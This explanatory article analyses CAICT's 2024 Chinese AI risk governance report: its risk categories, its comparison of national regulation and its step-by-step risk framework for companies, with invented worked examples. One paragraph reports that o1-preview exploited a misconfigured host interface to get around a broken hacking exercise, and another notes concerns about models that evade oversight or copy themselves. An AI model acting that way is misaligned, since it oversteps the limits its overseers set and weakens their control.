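# CAICT's Artificial Intelligence Risk Governance Report (2024)

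## What the report is and who wrote it

CAICT's *人工智能风险治理报告* (*Artificial Intelligence Risk Governance Report*) is a Chinese-language guide to how companies should find, rank and reduce the risks of the AI systems they build or run. CAICT, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, is a research institute under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). Its Artificial Intelligence Institute issued the report in December 2024 without naming individual authors. The subtitle translates roughly as "building an industry-oriented practice plan for AI safety governance".

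The main text runs to 31 pages in five chapters: an overview, how the understanding of AI risk has developed, a survey of governance around the world, the plan for companies, and recommendations. Under the plan, a company first organises itself for governance and then identifies, assesses and responds to risks in a repeating cycle. The report has no legal force. CAICT ends the preface by inviting criticism and correction.

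"Safety" in the subtitle translates *anquan* (安全), which also means "security". The word covers both avoiding accidental harm and withstanding attack. DigiChina's *Translation* of excerpts from an earlier CAICT white paper uses "security". But when CAICT and its partners released a set of company commitments in July 2025, they translated a single *anquan* as "Security and Safety" in the English title, which the Chinese site Secrss (2025) reproduced.

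The report's main distinction involves both senses. Inherent safety (内生安全) concerns problems inside an AI system, such as algorithms nobody can explain, poisoned training data and software backdoors. Derivative safety (衍生安全) concerns the harms that using AI causes to individuals and organisations, to society and the state, or to humanity as a whole.

### CAICT and its industry alliance

CAICT says it was founded in 1957 and calls itself a think tank for the government and an innovation platform for industry, in a profile carried by the mobile industry body GSA. It began in telecommunications and was formerly called the Chinese Academy of Telecommunications Research. DigiChina's *Knowledge Base* (2018), from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, describes it as a key technical certifier in the 5G network trials that MIIT oversaw. CAICT's experts also contributed to the Cybersecurity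 Law and sat on working groups of TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards.

CAICT has tested AI products for outside companies since 2018, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey by the think tank IAPS of Chinese bodies that do similar work to the British and American AI safety institutes. By March 2024, CAICT had evaluated more than 60 models from over 30 organisations, including Huawei and Baidu. Several experts told IAPS that companies take part largely for commercial reasons, because a good score helps persuade customers.

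CAICT does much of this work through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China (AIIA), whose members include companies and universities. By a 2021 count, the alliance had more than 500 members, most of them large companies that do not specialise in AI. CAICT provides the alliance's secretariat, and CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, is AIIA's secretary-general. The alliance drafted a self-discipline pledge for the industry in 2019. In December 2024, the same month as the report, it published voluntary safety commitments. AGORA, a database of AI governance documents, lists Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent among the signatories in its entry *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)*.

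CAICT advises a ministry, helps write standards, tests commercial products and runs an association whose members include makers of such products. These roles give its staff an unusually close view of what companies can do, but also require them to satisfy several groups at once.

### Ministry policy or a think tank's advice

Outside analysts describe CAICT as close to MIIT but distinct from it. DigiChina reads CAICT's white papers as a guide to how both CAICT and the ministry see a technology, and as MIIT's attempt to secure a role for itself while other parts of the party-state competed to set technology policy. The IAPS researchers found that CAICT experts often publish articles explaining the ministry's perspective. In January 2026 CAICT published a successor to the report, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026). Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, noted in ChinAI's *AI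 Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* that the successor's four authors had affiliations with CAICT, AIIA, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security.

Databases of AI policy do little to clarify whether CAICT's white papers are government policy or think-tank research. Digital Policy Alert's *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* records a 2021 CAICT white paper as a measure "adopted" by central government, but also calls CAICT a think tank. OECD's *White Paper on Trustworthy AI* (2025) includes the same text in a collection of policy initiatives and attributes it in part to a "PRC state think tank".

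The 2024 report is probably best read as advice. In the last chapter, CAICT asks the government to write standards for grading AI risks and to build a national risk database, and a statement of settled policy would be unlikely to include such requests. MIIT also shares responsibility for regulating AI with other authorities. In its newsletter AI Safety in China, Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, describes the Cyberspace Administration of China as the country's lead AI regulator. The report is therefore good evidence of what people around MIIT thought was practical for companies at the end of 2024, but much weaker evidence of what regulators would later require.

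### The work it builds on

CAICT presents its plan as a continuation of CAICT and JD Explore Academy's *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which it wrote with a research body of the e-commerce company JD. MacroPolo's *Beijing's Approach to Trustworthy AI Isn't So Dissimilar from the World's* (2021) called that paper China's first high-profile one on the subject. The 2024 report takes over its guiding principles: AI should be controllable and reliable, transparent and explainable, protective of privacy, clear about who is responsible, and inclusive. (In the opening chapter CAICT lists safety, transparency, fairness and accountability instead. It does not reconcile the two lists, though little seems to hang on the difference.)

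The policy advice changed more than the principles did. In 2021 the two organisations recommended commercial AI insurance, caution in research on artificial general intelligence, and more Chinese legislation on trustworthy AI. The 2024 report again includes insurance, as one way for a company to share financial risk. It does not repeat the call for more legislation. CAICT now asks for local pilots, grading standards, and laws that both guide industry practice and adapt to it.

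An older safety framework shows a second shift. CAICT's 2026 report dates it to 2022, but an edition under the same title appeared in December 2020. There, Wei Liang, Wei Wei and colleagues (2020), in *人工智能安全框架*, set out five levels of capability through which a company could progress:

- designing and building AI applications securely from the start;
- adding passive defences around them;
- using specialist staff to monitor and respond;
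- gathering intelligence on threats;
- taking lawful countermeasures against attackers.

CAICT researchers wrote the earlier framework under the guidance of MIIT's cybersecurity bureau and with partners that included Baidu, Tencent and the security company 360. They limited it to inherent safety and left harm from the misuse of AI mainly to law and regulators, although they expected companies to check that an application's purpose was lawful. The 2024 report does not cite this framework. It also uses the term "inherent safety" but defines its scope differently, and it includes derivative safety in what a company should manage. CAICT is therefore asking firms to take on harms that its own researchers had earlier assigned mainly to the state.

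Two more forerunners of the report came from AIIA. In December 2023 CAICT worked through AIIA to prepare a safety governance committee and released an "AI risk management system", which the report mentions only briefly. In April 2024 CAICT and AIIA launched the AI Safety Benchmark, a collection of test prompts for large models. By CAICT's count, it holds more than 500,000 test inputs on content, covering legal and political red lines, information leaks and social ethics. It also has more than 80 templates for manipulative prompts and several dozen methods that combine images with text, all for testing resistance to attack. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* gives a figure of 400,000 questions, perhaps because the collection was still growing.

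CAICT used only a small part of that stock in the first published round, putting 7,343 questions to eight models, seven of them Chinese and the eighth Meta's Llama 2. The questions fell into twelve categories, including gender bias, dangerous chemicals, corporate secrets and "anti-human tendencies". Each model received two scores. The responsibility score is the share of questions that a model answers accurately and appropriately, while the safety score also counts refusals as passes. A model that declined every question would earn a perfect safety score and a responsibility score of zero, so neither score means much without the other. CAICT published the results without saying which model had earned which score.

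Ding later checked three Chinese safety benchmarks in ChinAI's *Abandoned?* and found that only CAICT's was regularly updated. But the updates had become narrower, and the release for the first quarter of 2025 covered only hallucination, the tendency of models to state falsehoods as fact. The 2026 programme is broader again, with tests of coding models, agents and AI smartphones, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) write in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that the quality and nature of evaluations by CAICT and similar Chinese bodies are sometimes unclear.

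### The case for an industry-led approach

The report's thesis is that industry must do more of the work of governing AI. CAICT calls companies the core actors in risk governance because they are closest to the technology and have the resources needed for effective control. Government regulation needs this help, it says, because the technology moves quickly, products cross borders, and the supply chain involves many parties.

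CAICT argues that careful lawmaking takes time and usually lags behind innovation. Within about two years, the leading edge of AI moved from language models to agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, and to AI in robots. Industry codes, standards and technical tools can change sooner than laws can.

That is plausible, but the report offers little evidence that industry has been quicker. Its opening chapter cites 317 AI policies and regulations worldwide and 355 AI standards, but these totals are similar and don't measure speed. Chinese authorities also govern generative AI through departmental rules, which are quicker to issue than statutes. By CAICT's count, 252 generative AI products had completed the required filing by November 2024. Industry's tools have lagged too. In 2026 CAICT conceded that the sector still had no agreed system of safety benchmarks and that results from different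 testers were hard to compare.

Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argues in an essay summarised in AI Safety in China that fast-moving technology can be a reason to legislate early. Zhou rejects the idea that China can develop AI first and regulate it later, and finds the existing mix of principles and low-level rules fragmented and weakly enforced, but acknowledges that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether China needs a comprehensive AI law.

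The argument about national borders rests mainly on open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt. A flaw in one of them can spread to many countries, but each regulator has authority only in its own. CAICT observes that rules for such models are easy to write but hard to enforce. It wants industry bodies to run joint tests with foreign counterparts, make their tools compatible and join unofficial diplomatic dialogues. These measures could help developers who want to cooperate, but they do nothing about a user abroad who downloads a model and removes its safeguards. A trade association has even less power over that user than a government does. States can also cooperate across borders, and the report describes the summits and the network of public safety institutes through which they had begun to do so.

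CAICT's argument is strongest on the AI supply chain. One company may supply the data, another train the model and a third build it into a product. The report cites a 2023 Brookings warning that when a developer adapts a model someone else made, neither that developer nor the original one can see the whole system, which raises the chance of errors and loss of control. An outside regulator would usually see less than either of them. CAICT proposes that industry bring the parties together and get them to share information.

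Model developers have commercial reasons to keep their data and methods private, so they may not share them voluntarily. In its 2026 report, CAICT wrote that companies building on someone else's model often do not know its data or parameters and can only add safeguards afterwards. It also found that information about vulnerabilities remained scattered among firms, with no common platform for exchanging it. Both findings confirm the problem CAICT described in 2024 and suggest that voluntary disclosure had not solved it, so a legal duty to disclose might do more.

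An obvious worry about this approach is that companies would police themselves, judging the severity of their own risks and deciding how much to accept while standing to make money from a quick release. The bodies that might check them are not fully independent either. The affiliations listed in *Chinese SafetyQA*, by Tan, Zheng and colleagues, show that CAICT researchers and Alibaba staff together built a test of models' safety knowledge, and an Alibaba model was among the eight in the first benchmark round. Such joint work can improve a test, because developers know where their models fail, but it also gives a company influence over the tools used to test it.

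CAICT says that companies' self-discipline should complement state regulation, in a "positive interaction" (良性互动) between the two, and it counts compliance with filing and safety assessment rules among companies' duties. This answers the charge that CAICT wants to replace regulators, but it leaves open who would notice if a company judged its own product too leniently. CAICT recommends that outside testers monitor a model's safety once it is in use, a service CAICT itself provides, but the plan gives no outside body the power to overrule a company's assessment. By 2026, CAICT had also acknowledged that industry could hardly deal with job displacement or emotional dependence on AI through its own management measures alone.

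## How the report classifies AI risks and reads other countries' rules

The report's second chapter groups what companies should look for under inherent safety (problems inside the system) and derivative safety (harm from its use). CAICT describes both as triggers of risk. A system that makes wrong decisions creates operational risk, while discrimination or loss of privacy can do wider damage as use of the system spreads.

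Three months earlier, TC260 had similarly distinguished "inherent safety risks" from "safety risks in AI applications", as the English text in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) shows.

### Problems inside the system

Training data comes from the real world, so it inevitably contains some harmful material, and attackers can add more ("poisoning"). Careless labelling is another problem, because many models learn from the labels that people attach to examples. CAICT lists wrong answers, illegal content and bias among the results. Developers who fail to clean or anonymise their data may also leak personal information. The report's example is the social network X's privacy policy, which said in November 2024 that X would share user information with partners, who might train AI models on it. This is an odd example of a technical fault, since X was openly stating a business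 decision.

Deep learning models can have trillions of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts, and even specialists struggle to explain how a model reached a given output. This concerns CAICT partly for legal reasons, because it is hard to decide who is responsible for a harm if nobody can trace its cause. Attackers can also manipulate a model through its inputs, either by inserting hostile instructions (prompt injection) or by making small changes that cause errors.

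Others may steal, copy or alter a model's weights. CAICT treats such theft as a loss of intellectual property and trade secrets that harms fair competition and discourages research. It does not raise the risk that a thief could remove a capable model's safeguards and use it for attacks.

Software and infrastructure can contain backdoors. CAICT cites flaws revealed in October 2024 in ChuanhuChatGPT, Lunary, LocalAI and DJL, some of which could let an attacker run code remotely or steal information. The report calls these four projects open-source models, but they are tools for running, monitoring or building on models. They are a good example of a supply-chain problem because a company could choose a sound model and still be exposed through the software around it.

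### Harm from use

CAICT says AI can harm individuals and organisations through leaks of private or commercial data that users type into AI products, infringement of intellectual property, and crime. It cites a HK$200 million fraud in Hong Kong in February 2024, in which criminals used deepfakes (AI-generated imitations of real people). In May 2024, CAICT joined the International Telecommunication Union, Adobe, Microsoft and others in a programme on standards for watermarks and deepfake detection.

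For the state and society, the report's concerns are political disinformation and AI's effect on jobs. It cites a January 2024 estimate by the International Monetary Fund that AI will affect 40% of jobs in emerging markets and 26% in low-income countries. These percentages cover all affected jobs, so they don't show how many people will lose work. CAICT expects some jobs to disappear and new kinds to emerge.

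CAICT lists two dangers to humanity as a whole: the energy use and carbon emissions of training, and the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. It cites OpenAI's o1 model as an example of the weapons danger.

The boundary between inherent and derivative safety is blurry. Privacy leaks fall into both categories, depending on whether the information came from training data or from a user. Energy use counts as derivative, even though it arises while developers build a model, before anyone uses it. CAICT accepts that inherent problems extend into use. The scheme probably works better as a checklist than as a way to make one party responsible for each problem.

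The report also doesn't show which of the risks it lists are common. Its opening chapter cites Stanford's count of 123 major incidents of AI misuse in 2023, nearly twenty times the 2013 figure, and a claim by the Chinese security company Qi-An-Xin that deepfake fraud rose by 3,000% in 2023, but CAICT does not break either figure down by category.

### Four trends in thinking about risk

CAICT argues that people's understanding of AI risk has become more global, forward-looking and systematic, and more alert to the links between risks. It bases this claim mainly on a survey of declarations and reports from 2023 and 2024.

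CAICT argues for a global view because large multinational companies spread their technology quickly, along with its faults. It cites China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, which calls AI governance a common task for all countries, and the declarations from the first two AI safety summits. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, November 2023), governments including China's agreed that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature".

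CAICT wrongly says that the Seoul Declaration, issued at the second summit in May 2024, warns that transnational criminal groups could use AI for online fraud, election manipulation and disinformation. Neither the declaration, its annex nor the ministers' statement of the following day contains this warning. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources reproduced all three texts in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). China did not sign any of them.

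CAICT cites two sources as evidence of a more forward-looking approach. In the final report of a United Nations advisory body, about 70% of respondents feared that harm from AI would grow substantially within 18 months. An OECD study identified 38 possible future risks and marked ten as priorities.

The report cites three sources as evidence of the systematic trend. The first is the American standards institute NIST, which traces risk from a system's design to its retirement and from a single model to the whole ecosystem. CAICT names NIST's 2023 framework, but the footnote leads to NIST's 2024 profile on generative AI. The other two sources are a German government guide on generative AI and CAICT's own 2021 white paper.

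The fourth trend, that risks reinforce one another, has the strongest support. After the Bletchley summit, a group of 75 experts chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio prepared an interim report, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024). It has a section on "cross-cutting" factors, which by CAICT's account increase the likelihood and severity of many risks at once. Some are technical, such as unreliable systems, opaque inner workings and AI that acts with less supervision. Others are social, such as regulation that lags behind technology and developers who neglect safety under competitive pressure. A company that assessed its risks one at a time could easily miss these factors.

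CAICT also draws on *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), published in *Science* in May 2024, for the claim that advanced AI could worsen injustice, destabilise societies and enable automated warfare and crime.

### How much it says about frontier AI

The report spends only a few sentences on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and most of them relay other people's findings. In its own analysis in this chapter, CAICT mentions loss of control once, alongside wrong decisions, as an operational problem. It covers weapons in one sentence and the o1 example. CAICT also repeats the Bletchley warning that misuse or loss of control of frontier models could be catastrophic, and notes that the British AI Safety Institute treats autonomy and misuse as core risks. In its survey of summits, it reports that 16 companies promised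 in Seoul to set risk thresholds and to pause development and deployment if the risk became too great.

The report's sources contain more detail. The interim report that Bengio chaired has separate sections on loss of control and on the misuse of science, and its experts acknowledged that researchers disagree about how likely such scenarios are. The abstract of *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024), published in *Science*, warns of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems", which CAICT's summary leaves out. The Seoul ministers were more specific. The text of their statement from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources mentions models that might evade human oversight by deception or copy themselves without permission.

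Chinese researchers shared these worries. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University co-wrote the *Science* article and were senior advisers on the interim report. A more likely explanation is that CAICT was writing for companies in general, most of which do not train frontier models. The series CAICT drew on has since focused more on frontier AI. Its second full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), concentrates on "emerging risks" from the most advanced capabilities.

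### The claim about o1

CAICT writes that OpenAI admitted in September 2024 that o1 "significantly" increased the risk of misuse and carried the highest level of risk on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear questions. But OpenAI (2024) rated the risk in this area "medium", on a scale of low, medium, high and critical, in o1's system card, a safety document for a new model. Under its rules at the time, OpenAI could not release a model that still scored above "medium" with safeguards in place.

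OpenAI gave o1-preview, the early version of the model, a "medium" rating because it found that the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. The model could not enable non-experts to create one, because that takes practical laboratory skill. When specialists compared answers for accuracy, a version without the final safety training beat expert-written ones 72% of the time. OpenAI (2024) kept the "medium" rating when it published the card for the full o1 model in December, the month of CAICT's report.

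The error probably began in the press. According to Firstpost's *OpenAI's o1 model aka Strawberry can create bioweapons, comes with 'medium risk'* (2024), "medium" was the highest level that OpenAI had given any of its models so far. The sentence in CAICT's report is the same but lacks "so far", and its footnote leads to a Chinese telecoms news site, not to the system card. OpenAI later rated ChatGPT Agent, which it released in July 2025, "high", the second-highest level, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

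The September card also contained evidence on loss of control that CAICT did not use. When the target computer in one hacking exercise failed to start, o1-preview found a misconfigured control interface on the host machine and used it to launch a modified copy of the target, which printed the answer. OpenAI judged this benign but said it reflected "key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking", meaning gathering resources as a means to some other goal.

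### Five approaches to regulation

The third chapter compares how five jurisdictions divide up AI risks and try to control them.

| Jurisdiction | How it sorts risks | Controls that CAICT describes |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Four tiers: unacceptable, high, limited and low | The AI Act, an AI Office, standards for high-risk systems and an international convention |
| US | Mainly by threat to national security | An October 2023 executive order and voluntary promises by 16 companies to test models before release |
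| UK | By sector, with healthcare and consumer markets among the priorities | Sector regulators, a pilot scheme for testing new products, and Inspect, an open-source tool for evaluating models |
| Singapore | By who is responsible | Shared liability, no-fault insurance and public testing tools |
| China | By use, then by degree of harm | Filing, safety assessment and ethics review |

The summaries are short and leave out some important points. CAICT does not mention that the EU's AI Act places separate duties on the most capable general-purpose models, outside the four tiers. Its account of Britain is hard to reconcile with the report's second chapter, where CAICT describes the British AI Safety Institute as focusing on frontier models regardless of sector.

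Parts of the comparison are also out of date. According to Fudan University, the EU has since begun to adjust the AI Act to reduce its procedural burdens. In the US, the second Trump administration revoked the executive order that much of CAICT's account relies on.

China's rules concentrate on services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. CAICT says providers whose AI could strongly affect public opinion, human life and health, or public safety must go through filing and review, safety assessment and ethics review. By November 2024, providers had filed 252 generative AI products and registered another 57. Registration is a lighter procedure for applications that use a model already on file. Providers had also filed nearly 2,500 deep-synthesis algorithms, which generate or alter text, images, sound or video.

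CAICT sees these numbers as a good example for others. They show that the system operates at scale, but CAICT does not report how many products failed or what the assessments changed. The description of China as grading risks by harm is also somewhat premature, since CAICT was still asking the government for grading standards.

Singapore's approach most closely matches CAICT's concern with long supply chains. Each party bears responsibility according to its level of control, and insurance is meant to compensate users quickly when something goes wrong. CAICT also credits Singapore with "verifiable" (可验证) safety testing, and uses that word nowhere else in the report. The word refers to tests that developers run on their models with tools from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, including standard benchmarks and simulated attacks.

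Verification can also mean checking whether countries are keeping an international agreement, as inspectors do in arms control. The closest CAICT comes to proposing this is a platform through which countries would pool data on risks, develop monitoring tools and hold joint exercises, but it gives the platform no power to carry out inspections.

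## The framework for companies, step by step

Each of the four parts of CAICT's framework produces something the next one needs. A company repeats the last three parts as the technology and its surroundings change.

| Part | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational governance | Existing rules on security, data and privacy; information about suppliers | A dedicated team, written rules and agreements with suppliers |
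| Identification | Test results, monitoring data and user feedback | Descriptions of the risks |
| Assessment | Those descriptions, plus research on the legal, economic and social setting | A potential loss value and a priority for each risk |
| Response | The priorities, a budget and the available countermeasures | Countermeasures, an estimate of residual risk and a decision on deployment |

The sequence resembles the one in ISO 31000, the general international standard for risk management. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) summarises the stages of such standards as planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation.

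CAICT divides the work between two kinds of company. A technology provider prepares data, develops models and builds software and infrastructure. It should design for safety from the start and supply the tools to control risks. An application provider turns the technology into a product, adapts it to a particular business and monitors how it performs in use. The two should share information and plan their checks and responses together. CAICT does not say who should act or pay when a fault in the model appears only in the finished product.

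### Preparing the organisation and finding risks

Managers begin by agreeing on values such as safety, fairness and accountability. They train staff through lectures and case studies, and encourage them to take part in governance. A senior leader heads a dedicated team, with specialist groups for legal compliance and security technology, though CAICT does not say whether the team can stop a launch. Written rules assign duties at each stage, from the first analysis of requirements to testing, and include emergency plans. CAICT advises companies to build all this into their existing risk management, because AI risks interact with cybersecurity and privacy risks.

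Companies should also vet the suppliers of their hardware, software and data. They should then define each party's responsibilities in contracts or technical standards, and regularly review the supplied systems and data.

To identify risks inside a system, staff check four things:

- data, for unlawful sources, gaps, bias and signs of poisoning;
- models, for errors under simulated attack and for decisions that nobody can explain;
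- software, for vulnerabilities, backdoors, incompatible components and missing patches;
- infrastructure, for misuse of computing resources and untrustworthy hardware.

A red team searches source code and outside libraries for flaws, and attacks the model with manipulative prompts, altered inputs and known backdoor triggers. A blue team defends the system against these attacks and looks for malicious training data. Because testing misses many attacks, CAICT also wants companies to continuously watch for new attack methods and collect user feedback. Industry specialists help find risks particular to their field, and regular reviews cover law and ethics.

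Some of the listed techniques, such as encrypting a model's weights, reduce risks rather than find them. A more serious weakness is that CAICT gives only one sentence to methods for finding harm from use, recommending software that detects unusual behaviour and tools for reviewing development and use. But some harms come from a system's usual behaviour. In its 2026 follow-up, CAICT cites a class action against the American company Workday, whose hiring software allegedly issued hundreds of rejections, within seconds, to applicants over 40. Software that detects unusual behaviour might not flag such a system.

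### From a loss estimate to a decision

Assessment begins with risk analysis, in which the company gives each risk a potential loss value based on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. The company should count direct financial losses, damage to its reputation, civil damages, criminal penalties, and effects on social order and ethics. The report suggests tools such as probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the chance and consequences of an accident, and simulations of how an incident's effects would spread through a social network. The report gives no formula for the loss value and does not explain how to put a value on damage to ethics or social order.

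The company then compares severity, which here seems to cover both harm and likelihood, with risk acceptability, the amount of risk it is prepared to tolerate. CAICT considers the removal of all risk technically impossible and not worth pursuing. Its rule for setting priorities is as follows:

- severity far above acceptability means high priority;
- severity about equal to acceptability means medium priority;
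- severity far below acceptability means low priority.

The scheme has no category for risks moderately above or below the acceptable level. The gap above matters more, because those risks exceed the company's tolerance but do not clearly qualify for the extra resources given to high-priority risks. CAICT also gives no scale for measuring risk or acceptability and no numerical threshold for "far above", so two companies with identical estimates could rank the same risk differently.

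A high-priority risk gets its own team and budget, while others get a lighter response and monitoring. The company then uses a cost-benefit analysis to choose among four strategies:

- avoid the risk by delaying or cancelling deployment, if a high-priority risk would seriously affect a particular use and is hard to reduce soon;
- mitigate it, if cheap measures would make the harm less likely or less damaging;
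- accept it and keep monitoring, if it has low priority;
- share it through insurance, if the economic loss could be large but the effect on society small.

These instructions do not cover a high-priority risk that the company could reduce, but only at great expense.

To mitigate a risk, the company can clean the training data, protect it with privacy technology, fine-tune the model, or filter the model's inputs and outputs. It then estimates the residual risk and compares it with its risk tolerance to decide whether the system is fit for that particular use. If the measures fall short, the company improves or replaces them.

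### A worked example

CAICT gives no worked example, so all the numbers here are invented. A retailer plans to launch a customer-service chatbot. Its analysts estimate a 2% chance each year of a data leak that would cost 10 million yuan. The expected loss, or the average over many such years, is:

0.02 × 10,000,000 = 200,000 yuan a year

The retailer has decided to tolerate an expected loss of 50,000 yuan a year, and the estimate is four times that. Under CAICT's rule, the risk has high priority if four times the tolerance counts as "far above" it, and otherwise has no clear priority. Either way, the estimate exceeds the tolerance, so the retailer should not deploy the chatbot yet.

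It adds a filter that blocks answers containing personal data, which the analysts think will cut the yearly chance of a leak to 0.3%:

0.003 × 10,000,000 = 30,000 yuan a year

The residual risk is now within the tolerance, so the retailer can go ahead. The filter reduces the expected loss by 170,000 yuan a year, so on a simple cost-benefit test it is worth buying if it costs less than that.

The chatbot passes only if the chance of a leak is no more than 0.5% a year. A retailer could not tell from its own chatbot whether the chance is 0.3% or 0.5%, because those rates mean one leak in about 330 years and one in 200. It would need records from many similar systems.

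An average also doesn't show how large a single loss could be. A leak costing 10 million yuan could bankrupt a small retailer, even if the expected loss is modest. Ziosi and colleagues describe an established technique for this problem, risk-bearing capacity, which sets how much risk an organisation can take without endangering its stability. CAICT says that whether a risk is acceptable depends partly on a company's resources, which is compatible with such a limit, but it does not describe one.

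### Rare catastrophes

Data leaks are common enough for a company to estimate their risk at least roughly. No comparable record exists for attacks with biological weapons that AI helped to create. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that such an attack would cost 1 trillion yuan. If the yearly chance that a given model enables it is one in a million, the expected yearly loss is 1 million yuan; if the chance is one in a billion, the loss is 1,000 yuan. A developer with a tolerance of 50,000 yuan would hold the model back under the first estimate and release it under the second, with little evidence to show which was more accurate.

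In January 2026 CAICT conceded that companies struggle to carry out impact assessments, partly because the probability of some harms is hard to calculate. Its examples were job losses and the use of AI for biological or chemical weapons.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, had the same difficulty expressing the risks of frontier models as expected harm. For each type of attack, they multiplied the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtracted the harm that would have occurred without AI. For cybercrime, they started from an estimate of about $500 billion in damage a year, with a 90% confidence range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They found that public access to the most capable models would add more than $1 billion of harm a year across that range, but many of the other inputs were their own assumptions.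 For biological weapons, they judged that there was too little evidence to support any number.

Expected loss therefore seems a reasonable tool for recurring, documented harms, but a poor one for unprecedented catastrophes. The cost-benefit step has a similar limitation, since Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety decisions under great uncertainty. They discuss an alternative from climate and disaster planning, in which planners test each option against many possible futures, but this approach is largely untested for frontier AI.

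Another option is to treat certain outcomes as red lines and refuse to trade them off against benefits. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces this approach to humanitarian law, arms control and the ethics of absolute constraints. CAICT's 2024 plan has no such category. Its highest grade is "high priority", and even for those risks the choice of response depends on costs and benefits.

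### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

If the retailer had set its tolerance at 250,000 yuan, the chatbot would have passed without a filter, and customers would have faced a much higher chance of a leak. CAICT says that the company sets the tolerance against which it measures residual risk, so the people whose data might leak have no say in it.

The order of the steps adds to the problem. Under the standards that Ziosi and colleagues review, an organisation sets its criteria before it assesses risks. CAICT introduces the criteria after companies estimate their losses, and tells companies to adjust them flexibly. Managers who already know the estimate could choose a tolerance to fit it. A new law or a new use for the product can be a good reason to revise a tolerance, but CAICT does not ask companies to record or justify the change.

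One of CAICT's two partial answers is that law, regulation, industry standards, social ethics and economic development can all influence what risk is acceptable. Law sets a firm limit where it is specific, but the other influences are looser. CAICT also lists the company's own technical ability and resources. A company with limited ability or resources might accept less risk because it could not cope with a failure, or more because it lacked the means to prevent one. CAICT does not say which of these it means.

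The other answer is outside benchmark testing, which CAICT recommends for models in use. A tester could find that the retailer's filter misses more personal data than the analysts assumed and correct the 0.3% estimate, but could not show that the 50,000 yuan tolerance was too generous. The tests are also optional and may come after the launch.

In some older industries, the authorities set the limit. Ziosi and colleagues cite an American aviation standard under which failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. This leaves a middle band between the two British figures, which CAICT's rule does not have.

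### How frontier developers set their limits

Most safety frameworks that frontier developers have published since their promises in Seoul base risk thresholds on capabilities. If tests show that a model can do a specified dangerous task, the company adds safeguards or holds the model back. For example, OpenAI's "high" threshold for biology covers a model that gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat.

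A developer can apply such a threshold without estimating how many people will attempt an attack, so it suits rare catastrophes better than expected loss does. But Ziosi and colleagues point out that capability is only a proxy for risk, and that these thresholds often omit outside conditions such as who is likely to attack.

CAICT moved towards this approach in 2026. It told companies to set criteria for frontier risks and offered OpenAI's framework as a model, but still cited the old rule against releasing systems rated above "medium". OpenAI had released GPT-5 in 2025 while treating it as "high" on biology, a classification that Anterola and colleagues describe as precautionary.

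Companies' thresholds are still imprecise even when set in advance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from practice in high-risk industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. No company expressed its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity, and none documented how it had chosen its tolerance. Many thresholds used undefined phrases such as "meaningful uplift", which are no easier to apply than CAICT's "far above".

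The benchmark was deliberately demanding, and the scores are based on published commitments rather than practice. Anthropic, which scored highest, has since replaced the policy the researchers assessed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes these frameworks as the most detailed voluntary risk management organisations currently use, but says their effectiveness is uncertain.

Frontier developers also set their own limits, with uneven results. Anterola and colleagues compare how two models from April 2026 performed in a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in six of ten. OpenAI rated its model "high" and introduced safeguards, including a restricted-access programme. Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, so the stronger result required no action under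 it. The researchers propose a common minimum, under which any company whose model completes even one attack within a fixed computing budget would need stronger safeguards.

Some frontier frameworks measure a model's risk against that of models already on the market. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that this can gradually normalise intolerable risks. CAICT does not tell companies to compare themselves with rivals, which is an advantage, although a company that keeps adjusting its risk tolerance could also gradually come to accept such risks.

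CAICT's plan is weaker on stopping dangerous work early. Its strongest response is to delay or cancel deployment, but a highly capable model could cause harm before launch if someone stole it or misused it inside the company. Several frontier developers say they would halt development if their safeguards were inadequate. Stelling and colleagues found most of these promises unclear or heavily qualified, and none scored above 50%.

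### What CAICT asks of government and industry

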